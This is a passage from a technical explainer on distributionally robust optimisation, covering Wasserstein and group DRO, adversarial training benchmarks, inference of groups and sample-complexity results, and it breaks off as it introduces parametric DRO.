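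Any distribution in the ball is at most $\rho$ from the ball's centre, so subtracting $\gamma$ times that distance from the adversary's expected loss and adding $\gamma\rho$ never lowers the total. Every $\gamma \ge 0$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Proving that the best $\gamma$ makes this bound exact is harder. The search over distributions then becomes a separate search for each example, plus a search over $\gamma$.

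### A worked case

Let the loss be $z^2$ and the cost $(z-z_0)^2$, with $z$ a single number. The adversary maximises $z^2-\gamma(z-z_0)^2$. For $\gamma>1$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$z=\frac{\gamma z_0}{\gamma-1},\qquad \text{with value}\quad \frac{\gamma z_0^2}{\gamma-1}.$$

At $\gamma=5$ the adversary moves each point 25% further from zero. The loss at the new point is $1.5625z_0^2$, and subtracting the penalty of $0.3125z_0^2$ for the move leaves a value of $1.25z_0^2$, which is 25% above the original loss.

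At $\gamma=1$ the squares cancel and leave $2zz_0-z_0^2$, which grows without limit for any nonzero $z_0$, so the value is infinite and the adversary moves the point as far away as it can. The same happens for every $z_0$ when $\gamma<1$, because the loss then grows faster than the penalty.

The curvature of the loss minus the penalty changes sign at $\gamma=1$. The loss curves upwards at rate 2 and the subtracted penalty curves downwards at rate $2\gamma$, so when $\gamma>1$ there is a single peak, which an algorithm that keeps stepping uphill will find from any starting point. The same reasoning applies to any loss whose slope changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the input moves. With a squared-distance cost, $\gamma>L/2$ guarantees a single peak, so the inner problem is easy to solve however complicated the loss is.

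In this example, each radius $\rho$ corresponds to a penalty $\gamma$. Let $m^2$ be the average of $z_0^2$. Minimising $\gamma\rho+\gamma m^2/(\gamma-1)$ over $\gamma$ gives $\gamma=1+m/\sqrt\rho$ and a worst-case loss of $(m+\sqrt\rho)^2$. A penalty of 5 therefore corresponds to a radius of $m^2/16$, and the penalty falls as the radius grows.

### Linear models and norm penalties

For some linear models the calculation removes the adversary altogether. Suppose the model predicts $\theta^\top x$, the loss is the absolute error $|y-\theta^\top x|$, and the cost is the distance that the input moves, this time not squared. Moving $x$ by one unit changes the error by at most $\|\theta\|$. If the price is at least $\|\theta\|$, no move is worth making, and the inner supremum is just the current error. If it's any lower, the adversary profits from every extra unit and the supremum is infinite.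 The best price is therefore exactly $\|\theta\|$, and the worst-case loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-\theta^\top x_i|+\rho\,\|\theta\|.$$

This is norm regularisation, the standard remedy for overfitting, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the average loss. The radius of the ball is the strength of the penalty, and the choice of distance determines the norm. Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean length of $\theta$. Measuring distance by the largest change to any one input variable gives the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. For squared error and squared Euclidean distance, the worst-case average loss is $(R+\sqrt\rho\,\|\theta\|)^2$, where $R$ is the root-mean-square error on the training data.

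Kuhn and colleagues see this equivalence as a theoretical explanation for why regularisation works so well in practice. But for someone who already tunes a norm penalty on such a model, Wasserstein DRO offers a new interpretation of the penalty without changing the model.

The exact equivalence holds only for a limited class of convex losses and costs, but an approximate version holds for neural networks when the radius is small. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus the radius times the typical size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, where the radius is a distance, not a squared distance. In the absolute-error model, that gradient has length $\|\theta\|$ at almost every example, so the approximation gives the formula above. In a network, the gradient's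 length varies from image to image, so the penalty is on sensitivity to the input, which large weights may or may not produce.

### Training against the penalised adversary

Sinha and colleagues train with a fixed penalty weight $\gamma$ instead of a prescribed radius. At each step, the algorithm draws a training example $z_0$ and runs gradient ascent on $\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$, starting from $z_0$. It then updates $\theta$ by an ordinary gradient step, using the perturbed point as the training example. When the maximiser is unique, this gives the correct gradient of the robust objective, and the algorithm doesn't need to compute how the adversary's move depends on $\theta$.

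If the loss is smooth and the penalty for moving data points is large enough, the method provably converges to a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex problem. Searching inexactly for the worst-case perturbation adds a fixed error that doesn't accumulate. In the paper's implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

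The duality also provides a certificate. For a bounded loss, with high probability over the training sample, the worst-case loss within radius $\rho$ of the *true* distribution is at most

$$\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_i)\big\}+\text{an error of order }1/\sqrt n.$$

The bound holds simultaneously for every radius and every penalty $\gamma$. Apart from sampling error, it is exact when the radius equals the average transport cost of the adversary's moves. In the $z^2$ example with $\gamma=5$, that radius is $m^2/16$, and the bound equals the true worst case of $1.5625m^2$. At four times that radius, the same penalty gives a bound of $2.5m^2$, while the true worst case is $2.25m^2$.

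The error term grows with the complexity of the model, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use. Their plots of the certificate omit the term. A user can avoid the term by applying the duality to a particular test set, but then the guarantee covers only perturbations of that set.

A bound on the loss is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that ranking models by worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by worst-case accuracy only if the loss is essentially the error count. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, does not meet this condition. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is about 2.30 for an image that a network barely classifies correctly, with all ten scores nearly equal, but about 0.69 for one that it barely misclassifies, with two scores nearly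 tied and the rest negligible. Le and colleagues construct cases in which the model with the lower worst-case cross-entropy has almost no robust accuracy and the other has 100%. They also found pairs of trained image classifiers that the two criteria rank in opposite orders.

### What the experiments found

Sinha and colleagues' main image test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They set the penalty on perturbations so that the inner problem had a single peak for 98% of the training images. ERM, their method and three existing kinds of adversarial training all reached at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed test digits, so this level of robustness reduced accuracy very little. Under attack, every adversarially trained network did better than ERM, and theirs did best. When an attack caused their network to misclassify a digit, the altered image tended to look like the digit the network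 predicted.

Their other experiment is closer to an ordinary change of environment. An agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary nudged the state after each step. The team then changed the physics. Episodes ended when the pole fell or after 400 steps.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
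| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The agent's training included no heavy poles or strong gravity. Reweighting its experience could not have produced either, so this is the paper's clearest case for moving points. But the task is small, and the only comparison was with an agent trained without an adversary.

### Why the guarantee covers only small perturbations

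Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness, because a strong adversary requires a low penalty $\gamma$, and with a low $\gamma$ the inner problem no longer has a single peak. When they halved $\gamma$ on MNIST, the inner problem lost its guarantee for more than 10% of the images. Against large perturbations, their method then did worse than competing methods, particularly when the attacker could alter every pixel up to a fixed limit.

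No penalty is large enough for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common building block. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero and $L$ is infinite. Building on earlier work on network verification, Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Gradient steps still find harmful perturbations for these networks, but they can't show that nothing worse exists, so they can't provide a certificate. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units, such as the exponential linear unit.

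Smooth units make $L$ finite, but it may still be enormous. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) notes that upper bounds on a standard image network's sensitivity to its input reach about a million, even though this sensitivity is easier to bound than $L$. With a penalty on that scale, the adversary hardly moves the data points and robust training turns back into ERM. As the paper puts it, "the very condition that makes the problem tractable undermines its robustness". The method is therefore a heuristic whenever the penalty is low enough for the adversary to move the points meaningfully.

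### A limit for each point or a shared budget

The usual form of adversarial training, due to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, gives every example its own limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim p}\Big[\max_{\|z-z_0\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;z)\Big].$$

A Wasserstein adversary has one budget for the whole dataset. For the Wasserstein distance of order $r$, its moves must satisfy $\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|z-z_0\|^r\big)^{1/r}\le\varepsilon$, so it can move some points further than $\varepsilon$ by moving others less. Raising $r$ penalises long moves more heavily, and in the limit $r=\infty$ no point can move further than $\varepsilon$. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) proves that Madry's adversary is this limiting case, and that an adversary with a shared budget is at least as strong.

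The gap can be large. Take four correctly classified images whose distances to the nearest misclassified input are 0.5, 1.2, 1.2 and 3, and let $\varepsilon=1$. If the limit applies to each point separately, the adversary can flip only the first image, which leaves 75% accuracy. At order 2, the squared distances must total at most 4. Flipping the first three images uses 3.13, and the remainder is enough to move about a tenth of the fourth image's probability, so accuracy falls to about 23%. At order 1, it falls to about 16%.

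Trained networks show the same pattern. Bai, Jiang and colleagues attacked leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers built to resist per-point attacks. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Average accuracy was 57.66% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, and 45.46% when the attacker could share that budget across images at order 2. To reach the lower figure, the attack had to stop changing each image once the network misclassified it. Accuracy was 79% under a version that kept using the budget on misclassified images.

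Stronger attacks have since lowered the figures. Le and colleagues first search for the closest misclassified version of each image, then decide how much probability to move to each. On one CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% accuracy on clean images, a per-point attack reduced accuracy to 55.54%. With a shared budget of order 2, Bai, Jiang and colleagues' attack reduced it to 46.71%, and Le and colleagues' attack reduced it to 25.19%. At order 1, accuracy fell to 12.89%. Each of these results is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better search could lower it.

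Training against the stronger adversary isn't necessarily better. In Staib and Jegelka's MNIST test, the most robust network was trained against repeated gradient steps with a limit on how far each point could move. The attacker in that test had a per-point limit too, which favours a defence built for it. They also suggest that their algorithm may not have found the true worst case, or that a network trained against large perturbations loses some protection against small ones.

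Their argument for better protection on *unseen* data is that if the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training sample, then training with a radius of $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ covers every distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of the truth. The argument is neat but hard to use with images, because $\varepsilon_1$ may have to be very large. In the general bound that Bai, Jiang and colleagues cite, the distance between sample and truth shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ examples with $d$ input variables. Halving it takes eight times the data with three variables, and $2^{3072}$ times the data with the 3,072 variables of a CIFAR-10 image. Sinha and colleagues' certificate avoids this by using a measure of the model class's complexity, and other researchers have made extra assumptions to find rates that don't depend on the dimension.

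A shared budget is also hard to enforce on minibatches, because how far one image may move depends on all the others. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a budget for each batch. Before each batch, they measure how sensitive the loss is on a random tenth of the training set, then set the batch's budget in proportion to its own sensitivity. They used this method to fine-tune five RobustBench networks for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data). The networks became more robust to shared-budget attacks and kept their resistance to per-point ones. Gains were smaller for networks that had already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. Some of the improvement may not hold under a stronger attack, because the evaluation used the older shared-budget attack and Le and colleagues have shown what a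 better search can find.

### Smoothing the adversary, and recent results on deep networks

When the inner problem has many peaks, one option is to stop looking for the highest. Sinkhorn DRO adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which penalises the adversary for sending a point to a single destination. It then spreads each $z_0$ over a cloud of positions with density proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)}{\gamma\kappa}\right),$$

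where $\kappa$ sets the amount of smoothing. These are the exponential weights of the KL adversary, except that they now apply to every position in the input space and include the cost of getting there. In the $z^2$ example with $\gamma=5$ and $\kappa=0.1$, each point becomes a normal distribution centred on $1.25z_0$ with a standard deviation of 0.25. As $\kappa$ falls to zero, the cloud shrinks to the single best move and the method becomes ordinary Wasserstein DRO. Training then needs samples from the cloud, which takes time.

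Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead keep the sharp maximum. They observe that swapping two training points' destinations leaves the adversary's distribution unchanged, so an optimal adversary never chooses moves that a swap would make shorter in total. They show that climbing separately from each point, as Sinha and colleagues do, breaks this rule in as few as two dimensions, because nearby points can get stuck at different local maxima. Their multi-start method pools the destinations found for a batch, assigns each example the best one for it, and climbs again. A second method trains a neural network to produce the moves, with an architecture that rules out any that a swap would shorten.

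They compared these methods on CIFAR-10. The attack column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with a limit on how much each image can be changed. The new photographs come from CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, and the corrupted images have added noise, blur or weather effects.

| Training method | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | New photographs (%) | Corrupted (%) | Training time (s) |
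|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.1 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 81.9 | not given |
| Per-point limit (Madry) | 90.1 | 50.3 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 659 |
| Penalised, separate climbs (Sinha and colleagues) | 90.1 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.0 | 49.6 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 6,241 |
| Multi-start | 91.4 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 3,612 |
| Trained network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 4,037 |

A better search for the worst case clearly improves accuracy. The two new methods beat the older ones in every accuracy column, and under attack the best scores more than 7 points higher than the per-point method. Sinkhorn smoothing hardly changes the results here, though it takes nearly five times as long as separate climbs.

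In the column for new photographs, however, ordinary training came first, 4.6 points ahead of the best robust method. It also led by 3 points on a second new test set. These photographs are the closest in the experiment to the change of population that DRO is meant to guard against. They evidently differ from the training images in ways that small moves in pixel space don't capture, and for all the robust networks, protection against such moves came with lower accuracy on the new photographs.

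## The adversary as a chooser among known groups

The designer often knows of a more likely danger than small changes to pixels. A bird classifier may have learned to recognise ducks by the water behind them, for example, and will then fail when more ducks appear on land. Group DRO turns this sort of knowledge into an ambiguity set. The designer sorts the training examples into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the adversary may choose any mixture of them:

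$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}.$$

The adversary can therefore make a group as common as it likes, but can't pick out the hardest examples within it.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) argue that this restriction keeps the worst case realistic. A divergence ball wide enough to cover a large change of population also contains many implausible distributions, and the learner gives up accuracy to guard against them. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. An adversary needs a likelihood ratio of about 117 to produce a population of only blond men. A CVaR adversary with a cap that high could instead put all its weight on the 1,387 images with the highest losses, many of which may be mislabelled. Group DRO allows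 the same ratio, but with four groups the adversary has only three numbers to choose, and every choice gives a population that somebody could describe.

The best response is also trivial to compute. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss is therefore always optimal, and the objective becomes

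$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(x,y,\theta)\big].$$

### Training against the group adversary

An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the worst group at every iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm moves the weights gradually. It starts from an initial set of weights, such as equal ones, and repeats four steps:

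1. Draw a group $g$ at random, each with equal probability, and then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is the adversary's step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move the parameters by $-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learner's step size.

The last step is ordinary gradient descent with a weight on the example. Steps 2 and 3 are exponentiated gradient ascent. The derivative of the adversary's payoff with respect to $q_g$ is the loss of group $g$. Multiplying by an exponential instead of adding the derivative keeps every weight positive.

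In the earlier two-group example, the ERM solution is $\theta=0.1$, with a loss of 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B. If the adversary starts from equal weights with $\eta_q=1$ and, to leave out the randomness, uses both groups' losses at once, the weights become proportional to $e^{0.01}\approx1.01$ and $e^{0.81}\approx2.25$. This gives group B a weight of $2.25/3.26\approx0.69$. The gradient of the reweighted loss is $0.31\times0.2-0.69\times1.8=-1.18$, so with $\eta_\theta=0.1$ the learner moves to $\theta\approx0.22$. With these step sizes, B's weight later overshoots to about 0.86 before both $\theta$ and the weight spiral in to 0.5.

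These are the KL adversary's exponential weights, applied to groups instead of examples. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses groups of prompts, describes exponential weights as the adversary's best response when it also gets a bonus for spreading its weight. Sagawa and colleagues' updates differ in that they accumulate. A group whose loss stays above the others' keeps gaining weight, so even a small step size eventually puts nearly all the weight on it. Their run time was within 5% of ordinary training.

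### Three benchmarks and a failure

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each with a shortcut that works for most of the training data.

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind appear on their usual background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond or dark, and a model can use gender as a shortcut. In MultiNLI the task is to tell whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are unusually common in the contradictions, so a model can do well by relying on them. The smallest of its six groups, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains such a word, has 1,521 of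 the 206,175 training pairs.

The team fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with ERM before the slash and group DRO after it.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | not given |
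| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

In the top row, group DRO barely helped on CelebA and MultiNLI. Both methods fitted the training data nearly perfectly, with at least 99% accuracy on the worst training group. When every training loss is close to zero, the largest group loss is close to the average, so the adversary gains almost nothing by choosing the worst group. The models failed because what they had memorised about 1,387 blond men did not carry over to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly here, although group DRO scored 17 points higher on Waterbirds in their results.

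The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. A penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength did this for the image models, and so did stopping after a single pass through the data. The networks then had to get some examples wrong, and under ERM these were mostly in the rare groups, so regularisation on its own made ERM's worst-group accuracy much lower. With a strong penalty on CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 40.4% in training and 37.8% in testing, compared with 93.4% and 86.7% for group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 points below ERM's. On MultiNLI only early stopping helped, as a stronger penalty either failed to improve BERT or made it worse.

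Even these regularised models overfitted some groups more than others. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for overfitting to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

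where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, a group of 56 gets an allowance of 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03, so the learner has to fit the small group more closely before the adversary turns to the large one. This group adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it added about one point. With $C=4$ the adjustment went too far, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

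These results depend on a good validation set. The Waterbirds validation images are evenly split between backgrounds, unlike the training images, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for worst-group accuracy would be noisier with a skewed set.

### Could fixed weights do the same job?

A simpler method is to give the groups equal weight by sampling each equally often, with no adversary. After a search over penalties and stopping times for each method, the worst-group accuracies (%) were:

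| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling gets most of the benefit on the image datasets, and other researchers have since argued that it is often enough. But it did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group.

A small change to the two-group example produces the same kind of error. If group B's loss is four times as steep, $4(1-\theta)^2$, and A's stays at $\theta^2$, equal weights give $\theta=0.8$, with a loss of 0.64 on A and 0.16 on B. The robust solution is $\theta=2/3$, where both losses are 0.44, and the weights that produce it are two thirds on A and one third on B. The right weights depend on how the groups' losses respond to $\theta$, not on group sizes, so a rule based only on group frequencies can easily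 get them wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights always exist if the loss is continuous and convex in $\theta$ and both players' choice sets are convex and compact. These are the adversary's equilibrium weights, and finding them still requires solving the robust problem first.

For non-convex losses, there may be no fixed weights that produce the robust solution. In Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample, with two data points and one parameter, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every weighting of the points leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. The earlier square-root example also has no such weights. An adversary that keeps adjusting its weights may therefore be more powerful than any fixed weighting. Whether this matters for real networks is an empirical question.

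### How fast the two players converge

The convergence proofs treat training as a repeated game. After $T$ rounds, a player's regret, in the sense used in online learning, is the difference between its total result and that of the best single choice it could have made in every round. Let $L(\theta,q)$ be the expected loss, $R_\theta$ and $R_q$ the two players' regrets, and $\bar\theta$ the average of the learner's parameters over all rounds. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, then

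$$\max_q L(\bar\theta,q)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L(\theta_t,q_t)+\frac{R_q}{T}\ \le\ \min_\theta\max_q L(\theta,q)+\frac{R_\theta+R_q}{T}.$$

The first inequality holds because $\bar\theta$ does no worse against any fixed mixture than the learner did on average, and the adversary would have gained only $R_q$ more by playing the best fixed mixture throughout. The second holds because the learner did at most $R_\theta$ worse than the robust solution would have done against the same mixtures, and the robust solution's loss is at most the minimax value under any mixture. Standard methods keep both regrets at order $\sqrt T$, so the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$.

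Sagawa and colleagues' bound has this rate but is also proportional to $m$, the number of groups, so it takes on the order of $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples to guarantee a result within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-group loss. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) reduces this bound to $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of about 64 with 64 groups, by changing how the algorithm draws groups. The new algorithm picks each group with probability $q_g$, so high-loss groups come up more often, and the learner takes an unweighted step. The chosen group's weight then grows by a factor $e^{\eta_q\ell/q_g}$, where dividing by $q_g$ compensates for how seldom a low-weight group is drawn. A second version removes the logarithm, and Soma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the resulting rate by more than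 a constant factor.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, found that this analysis wrongly treats each player's losses as fixed in advance, when they depend on that player's earlier choices. They recovered the $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ bound with a different update that accounts for this dependence.

These algorithms draw either one example per round or one from every group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary from round to round, as it would if human reviewers with changing availability labelled the data. In each round, one example comes from a group drawn according to the adversary's weights, and any others come from groups picked uniformly from the rest. With $r$ examples in every round, the error after $t$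 rounds is of order $\sqrt{m\log m/(rt)}$. Doubling $r$ therefore halves the number of rounds needed to reach a given error, while the total number of examples stays the same.

Multi-distribution learning is a related line of theory about how many examples a learner needs when it can request more from any group during training. This number depends on the model class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. Taking the same number of examples from each of $k$ groups can require on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) that adaptive sampling needs only $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. For $d=1{,}000$ and 100 groups, that is about ninety times less data. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution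 learning* (2023) reached nearly the same bound at about the same time.

The reduction in sample size comes with conditions. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues' method returns a random mixture of models, and they show that requiring a single model from the class can raise the number of samples needed back to $dk/\varepsilon^2$. Collecting data in stages also takes time. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, prove that about $\sqrt k$ rounds of sampling are enough in general. If some model in the class makes no errors on any group, three rounds reduce the main term in the sample size from order $dk/\varepsilon$ to $d\sqrt k/\varepsilon$.

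Label noise increases the number of examples needed to handle several groups. With a single group and a constant rate of noise, the learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) show in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that $k$ groups require on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ additional examples unless the learner studies each group separately, even when one classifier is best for all of them. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the learner has to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of $25\%+\varepsilon$ in every group, and for $\varepsilon=0.01$ that takes on the order of 10,000 examples per group.

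None of this theory explains the benchmark results. The convergence proofs hold only for convex losses. The sample bounds assume that more data is available for whichever group needs it, so they don't apply to a designer who has 56 pictures of waterbirds on land and can't get more.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

The main drawback of group DRO is that somebody has to choose the right groups and assign every training example to one. Sagawa and colleagues tested imperfect groups on CelebA by replacing gender with a rough proxy, whether the person wore lipstick, and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, giving 64 groups. Group DRO with these groups still did much better than ERM, with 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups.

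Having too many groups is also a problem, because the adversary can put all its weight on one that is unusually hard or badly defined. Soma and colleagues suggest capping each group's weight, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues minimise the average loss over the $k$ worst groups, which amounts to applying CVaR to groups.

Other methods infer the groups from a model's mistakes, assuming that a model relying on a shortcut misclassifies exactly the examples where the shortcut fails. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a model briefly, then trains again with extra weight on the first model's errors. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses each one's confident mistakes on the other half to define groups for group DRO. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only a network's last layer on a small labelled set with balanced groups, without inferring groups. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026),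 in *ProME*, compare published worst-group accuracies (%) for these methods and their own. CivilComments is a set of online comments, grouped by the identities they mention, that a model must classify as toxic or not.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 83.1 |
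| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 | 79.0 |
| DFR | Validation, for fitting and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| ProME | Validation, for fitting and tuning | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Group DRO | Training, and validation for tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 83.4 |

On average, group DRO with inferred groups comes within 0.3 points of group DRO with human labels. The comparison is loose because each figure comes from its own paper's set-up, but it suggests that labelling every training example is often unnecessary on these benchmarks. Labelling only the validation set takes far fewer labels (19,867 images instead of 162,770 for CelebA), and both methods that fit a classifier to those labels have higher averages than group DRO.

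ProME penalises differences between two groups instead of using a worst-case player. It forms the groups by measuring how strongly the network's internal features support each example's correct label and splitting the training set at the median. It then refits the last layer on labelled validation data, as DFR does. Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that the refit matters far more than the inferred groups. On Waterbirds, four versions of the first stage differed by 12.2 points in worst-group accuracy before the refit and by only 1.25 points after it. The version without the penalty scored slightly higher after the refit than the standard one.

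The labelled data must also contain enough examples from the rare groups. When Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced Waterbirds training data, where the smallest group has 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 92.5% using validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the difference was less than 2 percentage points.

With no group labels at all, everything depends on whether the model's mistakes reveal the groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how well they should. Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer for a fraction $\rho$ of the data, and the first model follows it except with probability $\epsilon$. The share of its errors that come from the minority groups, where the shortcut fails, is

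$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, these groups account for 72% of the errors, although they make up only 5% of the data. If the model follows the shortcut less consistently, with $\epsilon=0.2$, their share drops to 17% and most of the errors come from the majority.

Garg and colleagues build a tree-shaped classifier that sends the examples it gets wrong to separate "hard" branches. These branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, about 3 points below group DRO on each. In a handwritten-digit task where the rare group is 8s, however, the tree scored 93.7%, no better than ERM's 93.9%. Group DRO with the true groups reached 96.8%. Garg and colleagues warn that their method can't isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn.

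## The adversary as a trained neural network

Group DRO requires someone to define the groups. Reweighting individual examples doesn't, but its adversary can put weight on any high-loss examples, whether or not they have anything in common. Michel and colleagues seek a compromise between the two by making the adversary a neural network that assigns a weight to each training example. The network isn't given any groups, so to raise the learner's loss it has to learn patterns in the data that predict where the learner fails.

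The best argument for this approach is that the failures a designer can fix are usually systematic. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 film reviews, of which 50 open with an unusual word and have a loss of 1.5 each. Another 20, scattered through the rest of the data, are sarcastic, ambiguous or mislabelled, and have a loss of 3 each. The other 930 have a loss of 0.1 each. At $\tau=0.5$, the KL adversary's exponential weights put 79% of the probability on the 20 scattered reviews and only 10% on the 50 with the unusual word.

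Now suppose the adversary's only input is whether a review contains the unusual word. It must then give the 20 odd reviews the same weight as the 930 easy ones, so it no longer gains by upweighting them. Under the same penalty, its best choice is to raise the share of the total weight on the 50 reviews that contain the word from 5% to 43%, while the odd ones get about 1%. A real network's input includes far more than one word, so its choices will fall somewhere between these two cases. But it can learn a shared pattern more easily than a list of unrelated reviews.

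The proposal also suits text, where the cost of moving a data point is hard to define. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, points out that there is no clear way to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning. A language model, however, already assigns a probability to every sentence.

### P-DRO: a language model as the adversary

Parametric DRO (P-DRO), the 2021 version of the idea, represents the adversary's distribution by a generative model $q_\psi$ with trainable parameters $\psi$. For text this is a small language model built like GPT-2. It reads a marker for the label, then predicts the sentence one token at a time, and the product of its predictions is the probability of the whole example. The problem it should solve is

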